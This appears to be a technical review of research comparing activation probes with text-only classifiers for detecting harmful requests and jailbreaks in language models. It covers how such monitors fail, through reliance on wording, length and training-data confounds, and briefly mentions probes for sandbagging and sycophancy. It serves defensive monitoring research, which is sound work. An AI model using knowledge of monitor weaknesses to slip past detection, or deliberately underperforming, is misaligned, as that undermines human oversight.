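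This baseline is useful partly because researchers can inspect its coefficients. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examines the coefficients of a TF-IDF classifier that detects jailbreak success from the model's response. The terms with the largest coefficients were instructional and procedural, and had little to do with harmful intent. Some successful jailbreaks contained no such language.

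An experimenter can fit a small classifier to sentence embeddings, which come from a model trained to give similar texts similar vectors. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the weights of a pretrained language model to fit the labelled prompts. Both methods can use knowledge from pretraining, so they are a fairer comparison for a probe than word counts.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that their probe clearly outperformed classifiers based on word statistics. The probe detects conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Many of these requests are harmless, so the result is only indirect evidence about detecting harmful requests or jailbreaks.

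GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages. The test data came from six other sources, including medical reports, social media posts and conversations with tool use. The best probe on the development data was an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily:

score = Σₜ α(t) · (v · h(t)), where α(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σₛ exp(q · h(s))

The vector v is a learned direction for high stakes, and q is a learned direction that determines how much each token counts. At layer 31 of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic examples and an average of 0.916 across the six outside datasets.

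The baseline was a support vector machine on TF-IDF features, trained on the same synthetic examples. McKenzie and colleagues report that it did significantly worse than the probe on the outside datasets, though they plot its scores without listing them. Vocabulary was a strong cue in training, where a simple word-count classifier was 88.9% accurate. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor" and "delightful" predicted low stakes. The probe could have learned the same cues, but it must also have learned something that generalized better to new sources.

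Even so, the probe was sensitive to individual words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency".

The probe also tended to do worse than some stronger text classifiers, including a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and a Llama-3.3-70B that was asked directly whether a conversation was high-stakes. The paper gives two different averages for the prompted 70B model, 0.929 and 0.970, both above the probe's 0.916. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model baseline. The probe's main advantage was that it needed about a millionth of the computation once the hidden states were available.

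### Hard negatives and an independent test set

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a comparison closer to jailbreak detection. It tested probes and text-only classifiers on plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak wrappers.

Tsatsos trained logistic probes on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain the same alarming words as its unsafe ones. The 450 prompts formed eight groups, each with one or two types of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts written to match them. Tsatsos held out each group in turn for testing and used only the other seven to train the probe and choose its layer.

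For an independent test, Tsatsos assembled 2,474 prompts that played no part in training. From the OR-Bench benchmark came 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, and Alpaca supplied another 500 ordinary instructions. The table gives AUROCs, with the OR-Bench column comparing its benign and toxic prompts:

| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.508 ± 0.194 | |
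| Single words | 0.679 ± 0.087 | |
| Single words and word pairs | 0.680 ± 0.129 | |
| Sequences of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 ± 0.080 | 0.640 (0.615–0.666) |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 (0.723–0.769) |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 (0.642–0.694) |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 (0.678–0.726) |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 (0.820–0.858) |

On XSTest, the probes beat the character classifier in every group for all four models, by an average of 0.149 to 0.203. The ± values are nominal 95% intervals, and Tsatsos warns that they are too narrow because any two training sets share six of their seven groups. The agreement among all four models is better evidence than any single interval.

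Prompt length alone performed at about chance on average, but its AUROC ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across the groups. Unsafe prompts were longer in some groups and shorter in others, so the effects cancelled out. Length can therefore be a confound in parts of a dataset even when its average AUROC is near 0.5.

On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At the default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. When Tsatsos used Alpaca as the benign class, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944. Changing only the benign prompts raised the Llama probe's AUROC from 0.669 to at least 0.944. A text-only classifier might gain as much, because Alpaca instructions differ from toxic prompts in topic and vocabulary.

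The study mainly tested whether a probe still works after its model is replaced. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to a distilled model made by training the same base model on reasoning text from a stronger model. Distillation rotated the mean-difference direction by 30° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.042 on OR-Bench, so the probes kept most of their advantage over the text-only baseline. A probe measures position along one direction, so changes perpendicular to that direction do not affect its score. But the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, so an operator would need to set a new threshold.

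These results are good evidence that probes can pick up more than word statistics in harmful requests. They don't show that probes outperform embeddings or fine-tuned classifiers, which Tsatsos did not include. A classifier that has to learn word meanings from about 400 prompts is at a large disadvantage against a pretrained model.

### Jailbreak detection from embeddings

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) of NVIDIA showed that classifiers using text embeddings can do well on actual jailbreak prompts. They used 1,580 jailbreak prompts and 15,505 other prompts, most of them from Shen and colleagues' collection. The regular prompts in that collection are harder to distinguish from jailbreaks than Alpaca's short instructions are.

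Galinkin and Sablotny compared four embedding models and several classifiers. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They also tried neural networks and nearest-neighbour search. Random forests did best with three of the embeddings and a neural network with the fourth. These are the results for the best detector, a random forest on 768-number embeddings from a Snowflake model:

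| Test set | F1 | Benign prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the combined data | 0.83 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| JailbreakHub | 0.96 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| ToxicChat | 0.28 | 0.2% | 81.3% |

The prompts in JailbreakHub, which the paper presents as the most realistic test, also come from Shen and colleagues, so the detector had probably seen many of them in training. That would explain why it did better there than on held-out data. ToxicChat, a set of 10,164 conversations with about 226 labelled jailbreaks, is a more independent test, and the detector missed most of its jailbreaks. PromptGuard, a fine-tuned text classifier, had a higher F1 than the detector on ToxicChat (0.53) but flagged about half of the benign prompts in JailbreakHub.

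Kadali and Papalexakis tested hidden-state classifiers on jailbreaks from the same collection, but with different benign prompts, class balance and splits, so comparing their scores with Galinkin and Sablotny's cannot establish which method is better. Still, Galinkin and Sablotny showed that a detector can separate most of these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts without access to the protected model.

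A direct comparison of hidden states and text has to use the same prompts for both. *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security* (2025) does this with prompts labeled jailbroken or safe. It trains a support vector machine on the hidden states at every layer and another, with the same settings, on MiniLM embeddings of the prompts. This rules out the choice of classifier as the reason for any difference in results. But MiniLM is far smaller than most chat models, so better results from the hidden states could be due to model size.

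*AttentionDefense* (2025) detects jailbreaks from a small language model's attention, which is related to hidden states but not the same. It compares this method with a wider range of baselines: classifiers on TF-IDF features, MiniLM embeddings and OpenAI's ada-2 embeddings, as well as GPT-4 as a detector. The embedding classifiers are trained on jailbreaks from one collection and benign prompts that a GPT model generated from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Because the two classes come from such different sources, even a weak baseline could score highly, leaving little room for any method to show an advantage.

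Embedding models also limit how much text they accept. Two of the four that Galinkin and Sablotny tested accept at most 512 tokens, which is shorter than the average jailbreak prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection. If the harmful request comes at the end of a long wrapper, such a model may never receive it. A probe that processes the full prompt would then perform better because it had more text, so a fair comparison should give both methods the same input.

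### Measuring the gain

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, defines the contribution of hidden states as

h_adds = (highest probe accuracy across layers) − (accuracy of the strongest prompt-only baseline)

with both accuracies measured on the same folds. The four baselines are TF-IDF, a set of numerical text features, those features plus the question's subject area, and all of these plus its expected difficulty. The study concerns factual questions, not harmful requests or jailbreaks, but the definition applies to any probe.

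Comparing probes with text-only classifiers can change the ranking of results. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. The best text-only classifier scored 95.2%, mostly because the questions named a year, so the hidden states added only 3.0 points. Another probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, was less accurate but was better evidence that hidden states contain useful information beyond the text, because it beat the text-only classifier by 7.4 points, about four times the standard deviation between folds.

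As in any layer sweep, taking the highest accuracy biases the result upwards. There are 29 attempts for the probe, one for each stored layer, and four for the baseline. Kazei's tests with shuffled labels suggest that gains of about one percentage point should not count as evidence. Choosing the layer on training data, as Tsatsos did, avoids this bias.

The gain also needs its own confidence interval. One way to get it is a paired bootstrap:

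1. Score every test prompt with both the probe and the baseline.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed.
3. Compute both AUROCs on the new set and subtract the baseline's from the probe's.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

Pairing matters because both classifiers tend to do worse when a sample happens to contain difficult prompts. If the standard errors of the two AUROCs are s₁ and s₂ and their correlation is ρ, the standard error of the difference is

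√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ · s₁ · s₂)

In Tsatsos's results for Llama on OR-Bench, for example, the gain was 0.029, and the separate intervals imply a standard error of about 0.013 for each classifier. If the classifiers' errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −0.007 to 0.065. With a correlation of 0.5, it would run from about 0.003 to 0.055 and exclude zero. The overlap between the two published intervals therefore does not show whether the probe was better.

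If several test prompts share a wrapper or a harmful request, the bootstrap should resample them as a group. Otherwise it treats near-copies as independent evidence and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### Ties and wins can both mislead

A probe and a text-only classifier with the same accuracy may still rely on different cues. If each classifies 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly, they could fail on the same 100 prompts or on two sets of 100 with no prompts in common. In the second case, at least one of them is right on every prompt, so their predictions are complementary.

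Researchers can check whether tied classifiers make different errors by counting the prompts that only one gets right, or by training a third classifier on both scores. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the probe's score with that of a language-model classifier often beat either one alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. A tie near 100% is even less informative, because an easy test set leaves almost no errors to compare. In all these cases, the dataset gives no evidence that hidden states have an advantage, but the probe may still do better on harder prompts.

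A probe may outperform a text-only classifier only because the classifier is weak. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model benefits from what that model learned in pretraining, while a TF-IDF classifier starts with no knowledge of language. Another large model might extract the same information from the text, so the probe's better performance is weak evidence that the hidden states reveal something about how this particular model handles a prompt. This matters little to an operator who already runs the large model and wants a detector that adds little computation.

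Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, address this with a baseline of the same size. They studied sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with a user's hint, and prompt injection, but not jailbreaks. Their monitor is a small set of added weights that reads the model's stored internal vectors after the model answers and predicts whether the hint or injection changed the answer.

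For the baselines, the researchers ran the same model on an altered version of the exchange and trained a new monitor on the resulting vectors. They paraphrased the input, put the whole exchange into a single user message, or added a system prompt describing the exchange as a replay. For four models, monitors trained on the original vectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the single-message version and 0.87 to 0.91 for the paraphrased version. Across all settings, the original vectors improved on the strongest baseline by at most 0.014.

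Most of the monitors' success therefore came from having a capable model read the text and did not require the vectors from the original run. The experiment does not show that a different model of the same size would do as well, because the same model probably produces similar vectors when it rereads nearly identical text. The original vectors helped more on examples where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour.

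Whether the same holds for jailbreaks may depend on the label. A request for malware is harmful whichever model receives it, so any strong text classifier could recognise it. Hidden states should have a better chance of adding information when the label is jailbreak success, because success depends on the particular model and a text-only classifier would have to predict that model's behaviour without access to its internals.

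## Tests that remove the harm and keep the wording

If a text-only classifier does as well as a probe, the wording of the prompts is enough for a high score, but the probe may not rely on it. Researchers can test this more directly by editing harmful prompts to ask for something harmless in almost the same words and checking whether the probe still flags them. Wang and colleagues (ACL 2026) combined such edits with a text-only baseline and tests on unseen datasets, and concluded that probes learn sentence patterns and trigger words instead of harm. Almost all of their harmful prompts are plain requests without jailbreak wrappers, so the study is about detecting harmful requests rather than jailbreak prompts.

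### From near-perfect accuracy to almost none

The team tested seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. When the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, accuracy was at least 98% for every combination of model and datasets.

Their text-only baseline was naive Bayes, which treats each word in a prompt as a separate piece of evidence:

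score = log(P(harmful) / P(benign)) + Σ log(P(word | harmful) / P(word | benign))

The sum runs over the words in the prompt. If a word makes up 0.2% of the text in harmful training prompts and 0.01% in benign ones, each occurrence multiplies the estimated odds that the prompt is harmful by 20. Wang and colleagues applied the method to single words, word pairs and word triples, leaving out any that occurred in only one prompt. With single words and pairs, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most combinations. They call this comparable to the probes, which is generous, since a classifier with 95% accuracy makes ten times as many errors as one with 99.5%. Still, a method that uses almost no information about word order can classify most of the prompts correctly.

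The probes did far worse on unseen datasets. For this test, they learned from Alpaca as the benign class and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The second contains the questions that Shen and colleagues asked with and without jailbreak prompts. The table shows three of the seven models:

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
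|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Across all seven models, the probes detected between 0% and 43.4% of the unseen harmful prompts. Probes on larger models were no more reliable. For example, when trained on BeaverTailsEval, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama detected 16.7% of AdvBench, compared with 41.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The training set mattered more than model size. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval did better than those trained on ForbiddenQuestions in every model and on both test sets.

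### Accuracy when every test prompt is harmful

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on them is its recall at a threshold learned from other data. Recall near zero is a serious failure if the detector is used without adjusting that threshold, but the probe could still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones and have its threshold in the wrong place.

The Dolly column gives some of the missing information. Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags and f the share of benign ones. In a share r(1 − f) of all harmful-benign pairs, the probe flags only the harmful prompt, so it must have ranked the pair correctly. In a share f(1 − r), it flags only the benign prompt and must have ranked the pair wrongly. The order of the remaining pairs is unknown, so

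r(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − r)

The AUROC for AdvBench against Dolly could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.92 for the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval, and anywhere from 0.01 to 0.90 for the Gemma-3-27B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would be about 0.73 for the Llama probe and 0.24 for the Gemma probe. A new threshold would then help the Llama probe somewhat but not the Gemma probe.

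The study includes 28 such comparisons (seven models, two training sets and two harmful test sets). In 14 of them, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. Misplaced thresholds are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and many of these probes probably ranked the prompts badly as well.

The same probes flagged very few Alpaca prompts, so they might have ranked AdvBench prompts above Alpaca prompts almost perfectly. Tsatsos's probes likewise ranked toxic prompts well above Alpaca prompts, but missed many of the toxic prompts at the default threshold. Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from the threshold.

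One-class datasets are common in this field. Of the 18 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of malicious-prompt classifiers, six have only malicious prompts and five have only benign ones. A simple remedy is to rank every malicious set against the same pool of benign prompts. David and Fomin (2026) did this in *Prompted to Discriminate* with a mixture of jailbreaks, prompt injections and other unsafe requests. This let them compute an AUROC for all nine of their datasets with malicious prompts, though only four of those include benign prompts.

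With HarmBench left out of training, their probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of about 0.81 on it. The probe was trained on many more datasets than the one from Wang and colleagues, so this result doesn't correct theirs, but it shows that a probe on this model can do better than chance on HarmBench without training on it. The AUROC also depends on how closely the benign prompts match HarmBench in length and format.

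### Harmless requests in harmful sentences

For the editing test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. In their example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". The correct label for an edited prompt is benign, so accuracy on edited prompts is the share that the probe lets through. GPT-4o then paraphrased the edited prompts, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the sentence structure and the typical phrasing of instructions. The table gives accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign class:

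| Model | Dataset | Original | Edited | Edited and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

For Llama and AdvBench, the false-positive rate was 79.4% on edited prompts and 4.0% after paraphrasing. Two other harmful datasets and a second benign training set (Dolly) gave similar results. Across all the tests, the probes classified between 8% and 37% of the edited prompts as harmless.

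The experiment is good evidence that these probes relied heavily on the form of the sentence. The false positives would not be explained just by the prompts being outside the training data, because Dolly's prompts were also outside it, and the probes flagged at most 21% of those in the earlier test. But several features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain.

The probes were probably trained on the harmful originals of most edited prompts. The HarmBench results come in steps of half a percentage point, which fits a test on all 200 edited prompts, not on the 40 that a 20% split would hold out. "How to make a bread" is nearly a copy of a training prompt labelled harmful. A probe that partly memorises its training examples would flag the edited version because of this similarity, even if it would correctly classify a new harmless request in the same form. Zhang and colleagues withdrew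 a result because of a similar overlap between training and test requests.

The JailbreakBench result, in which the probes classified only 8% to 18% of the edited prompts as benign, may have a further problem. The percentages are consistent with a harmful class of 200 prompts, but the benchmark has only 100 harmful requests, each paired with a benign one. If the benign requests were included in the harmful class, the probes were trained to ignore the difference that the editing was supposed to create.

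Some of the edited sentences are also unnatural. The instructions to GPT-4o ask for harmless words that sound or look like the originals, and one example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A language model could easily read "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", and some of the original harm would then remain in the hidden state. An edit can also leave suspicious context in place. If "bomb" became "book" in a request to build a bomb without alerting the police, a person might hesitate over the result too.

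The paraphrasing step has a different weakness. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and an earlier OpenAI model wrote Alpaca, so the paraphrases may resemble the benign training data in style. The experiment also lacks a fourth group of prompts. For Llama and AdvBench, the results are:

| | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Nearly all flagged | Not tested |
| Harmless content | 79.4% flagged | 4.0% flagged |

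If the probe flagged most paraphrased harmful prompts, it would be responding to harm as well as form. The low recall on unseen datasets makes it more plausible that the probe would miss most of them, which would mean it responds almost entirely to form. However, the prompts in those datasets differ from the training prompts in topic as well as form.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger words separately, using XSTest's safe prompts, and found false-positive rates between 40% and 80%. But these prompts are also short questions, a form that may have been more common in the harmful training data than in the benign data, so the false-positive rates don't show how much the trigger words and the question form each contributed. Comparing the results with those for XSTest's unsafe prompts would help. For example, a probe that flagged 60% of the safe prompts and 95% of the unsafe ones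 would be detecting something besides the shared vocabulary.

### How the training data can cause both failures

The same training data can produce both the misses on unseen datasets and the false positives on edited prompts. Suppose a hidden state has two components, the first for harm and the second for the sentence form typical of the harmful training set. Harmful training prompts lie at (1, 2) and benign ones at (0, 0), so the two classes differ twice as much in form as in harm. The mean-difference direction is (1, 2), and a support vector machine would learn the same direction from these two points. The threshold lies halfway between the classes, at a dot product of 2.5 with this direction.

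| Prompt | Hidden state | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar form | (1, 2) | 5 | Flagged |
| Benign, like Alpaca | (0, 0) | 0 | Passed |
| Harmful, unfamiliar form | (1, 0) | 1 | Missed |
| Edited to be harmless, familiar form | (0, 2) | 4 | Wrongly flagged |

Both errors occur whenever a prompt's form moves the hidden state further than its harm does. The probe would still score every harmful prompt of unfamiliar form above every Alpaca-like prompt, giving an AUROC of 1.0, but its recall would be zero because none of those harmful prompts would reach the threshold. The AUROC would be 0 if the same harmful prompts were compared with the edited prompts, because every edited prompt would score higher.

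The hidden states in this example contain a usable harm component, but the probe gives more weight to form because harm and form always occurred together in training. If the benign training data also included harmless prompts at (0, 2), a support vector machine would learn the direction (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5 and label all four prompts correctly.

Wang and colleagues didn't include harmless prompts of this kind in training, so their results apply to probes trained on ordinary benign datasets and don't establish the limits of what hidden states contain. In one case, replacing Alpaca with Dolly as the benign training set raised Gemma's accuracy on edited MaliciousInstruct prompts from 11% to 37%, though most of the changes were smaller.

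Direct evidence from a related task shows that better training data can correct such errors. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) added harmless look-alikes to the training data of prompt-injection probes for six models, and false alarms on look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. Tsatsos's probes, trained on data that included XSTest's hard negatives, also did well on groups of XSTest prompts left out of training.

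### Layers, classifiers and base models

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on unseen prompts with hidden states from three depths, using Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval for training and AdvBench for testing:

| Model | Layer | Accuracy on familiar datasets | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
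| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

The paper describes the earliest position as the "first layer (after embedding)", which could mean either the embedding vectors or the output of the first layer. The embedding vectors would show only which token came last, so the probe's accuracy would have to come from something like the final punctuation mark. The first layer's output includes one round of attention, so the probe could detect roughly which words were in the prompt, but probably little about how they fit together.

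On either reading, very simple cues can separate these datasets with 94% to 98% accuracy. A probe's 99.5% accuracy at a later layer is therefore weak evidence that it detects harm, because most of that accuracy was available before the model had done much processing.

The later probes may also use cues that the first-layer probes don't. They made fewer errors on familiar datasets than the first-layer probes and caught 8 to 18 percentage points more of AdvBench. Later layers may add some information about harm, but the improvement could also come from differences in where the scores fell relative to the threshold.

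Changing the classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a neural network with 100 hidden units all had 99.0% accuracy on the original data and about 23% to 30% on edited prompts. On the paraphrased prompts, the neural network reached 90.2% and the support vector machine 82.7%. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the problem is inherent to probing. But all three classifiers learned from the same prompts, in which the harmful ones also differed in form from the harmless ones, so the training data could explain the results equally well.

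Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, had little effect either. Probes caught 33.1% of AdvBench on the base version of Gemma and 34.2% on the instruction-tuned version, compared with 46.7% and 41.7% for Llama and 45.7% and 43.4% for Qwen. The base models did better in two of the three families, although Wang and colleagues describe the tuned models as slightly better at this test. Like Kadali and Papalexakis's tests, the results on base models show that the probes don't depend entirely on refusal training.

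When told to answer "Yes" if a prompt was harmful and "No" if it was safe, the models themselves (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B) correctly classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. The comparison doesn't include the edited prompts, so it doesn't show whether familiar sentence forms would also mislead the models.

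The instruction also changes the hidden states. A model may compute whether a request is harmful only when it has to report the answer, in which case hidden states from an ordinary run would contain less of this information. David and Fomin found some support for this. When they added an instruction to classify the message after the user's text, the AUROC of their Llama probe on HarmBench rose from about 0.81 to 0.91. On average over their datasets, an instruction that called the classes only "A" and "B" helped about as much as one that called them malicious and benign, so the instruction doesn't need to mention harm.

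Wang and colleagues also plotted the hidden states along the directions in which they vary most. The edited prompts lay close to the harmful originals, while prompts from unseen datasets formed separate clusters. In the two-component example, most of the variation comes from form, so a plot along the single most variable direction would place edited and harmful prompts close together even though another direction separates them perfectly.

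### When removing words reverses the ranking

*The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports an even larger effect of wording. When the researchers removed the words that best predicted the malicious-intent label from the prompts, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models. They interpret the probes as sophisticated keyword counters. Malicious intent is closer to a harmful request than to a jailbreak wrapper.

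An AUROC below 0.10 means the scores still separated the two classes, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign of every score would give an AUROC above 0.90, whereas a loss of signal would give about 0.5. A detector that only counted keywords would give every prompt the same score once those keywords were removed, for an AUROC of 0.5, so some other property must have separated the classes.

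The editing could have introduced such a property. If the malicious prompts lost more words than the benign ones, they would be shorter and less grammatical, and a probe trained on complete sentences might give them low scores. A benign prompt could also keep a mildly alarming word that wasn't on the list, while the malicious prompts had lost all of theirs.

If the researchers trained new probes on the edited prompts, cross-validation is another possible cause. For example, removing the verbs would turn both "How do I steal a car?" and "How do I wash a car?" into "How do I a car?" If the malicious version is in the training set and the benign one is in the test set, the probe will give the benign prompt a high score. Many such pairs split between training and test would systematically reverse the ranking.

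Leaving out one prompt at a time can have the same effect without any pairs. With 50 malicious and 50 benign prompts and no useful features, a classifier can do no better than predict the share of malicious prompts in its training data. That share is 49/99 when the test prompt is malicious and 50/99 when it is benign. Every benign prompt therefore scores slightly higher than every malicious one, and the AUROC over all the test prompts is 0.

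If the reversal comes from broken sentences or the way the data were split, the score of 0.10 is little evidence of how the original probe worked. Testing the original, unchanged probe on prompts with the same number of words removed at random would show how much of the drop comes from damage to the text. The drop from 1.0 does show that the probe's ranking was not robust to the loss of those words, but some of them probably expressed the harmful intent. For example, "steal" predicts the label but also makes the car question harmful, and a person couldn't judge that question without it either.

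Removing text has had milder effects in settings without harmful requests or jailbreaks. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as those in a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. A perfect probe that lost 38 points would still score 0.62, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

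The researchers behind *The Illusion of Intent* also tested probes on benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which avoids broken sentences. Standard probes had further weaknesses on these pairs. As a remedy, the researchers propose Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on pairs instead of separate prompts. A common way to train on pairs is to minimise

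−log σ(w · (h₁ − h₀))

where h₁ is the hidden state of the malicious prompt and h₀ that of its benign partner. Any component that is the same in both prompts cancels out in the subtraction, so the probe gains nothing by giving weight to a shared topic or sentence form. The researchers report that their method was much more robust than standard probes on pairs with the same vocabulary, but they describe this test as a preliminary pilot study.

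## Matched harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Matched pairs can show whether a probe separates a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic. One request in a pair might ask for a text message that tricks bank customers into revealing a login code, and the other for a notice that teaches customers to recognise such messages. Both concern the same fraud, but only the first would help someone commit it. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request can't provide this test, because it keeps the rest of the sentence but changes the topic.

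*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. None of the requests has a jailbreak wrapper, so the study tests how well probes detect harmful requests rather than jailbreak prompts. The probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair above the harmless one, but at their original threshold they also flagged most of the harmless requests.

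### The probe and the pairs

The probe follows a design from Llorente-Saguer's *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026). It is a mean-difference direction fitted to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and it uses maximum pooling at one layer. Schwarz used separate prompts to choose the layer and to check the result.

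Schwarz removed the final punctuation from every prompt. Llorente-Saguer explains that AdvBench requests always end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions typically don't, so the full stop alone would separate the two datasets almost perfectly. Schwarz also read at most 64 tokens of each prompt. This limits how much maximum pooling can favour long prompts, but it doesn't remove length differences below that limit. The two training classes still differ in topic, style and source, and the matched pairs test how much the probe depends on such differences.

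The main set, Twin-70, has seven pairs in each of ten categories. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-32B wrote two candidates for each pair, and Schwarz reviewed all 140 by hand, accepting 132. A request counted as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone cause harm. Its harmless partner had to be similar in form and ask for legitimate work on the same topic, such as moderation, research or prevention. Three other sets contain 43, 120 and 217 pairs.

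Each Twin-70 request has 20 to 38 words, but Schwarz doesn't report matching the lengths within pairs. If one request had 38 words and the other had 20, the largest possible difference, a pooled component of pure noise would be higher for the longer request about 66% of the time. This would distort the results only if one class were usually longer. In an earlier version of the paper, length alone had an AUROC of 0.44 on a different selection of 70 pairs, so length was probably not a major cue.

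The pairs match more closely in topic than in form. An automated judge compared the two requests in each of the 450 pairs twice, once in each order. It rated the topic as the same in 92.9% of the 900 comparisons and the form of request as the same in 72.1%. Its labels matched 94.2% of the manual labels. Excluding the pairs with disputed labels changed no AUROC by more than about 0.02, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

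### Correct order without a common threshold

On new prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 in all five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5-32B. On Twin-70, the AUROC was only 0.701 to 0.860, but the harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner in 82.9% to 92.9% of the pairs.

Schwarz then applied the threshold from the AdvBench and Alpaca data without changing it. The probes caught 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests in Twin-70, but they also flagged 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless partners. The Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests in Twin-70 and 447 of 450 across all four sets.

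Three invented pairs show how a probe can order every pair correctly and still have no good threshold:

| Topic | Score of harmless request | Score of harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices | 2 | 3 |
| Picking locks | 5 | 6 |
| Explosives | 8 | 9 |

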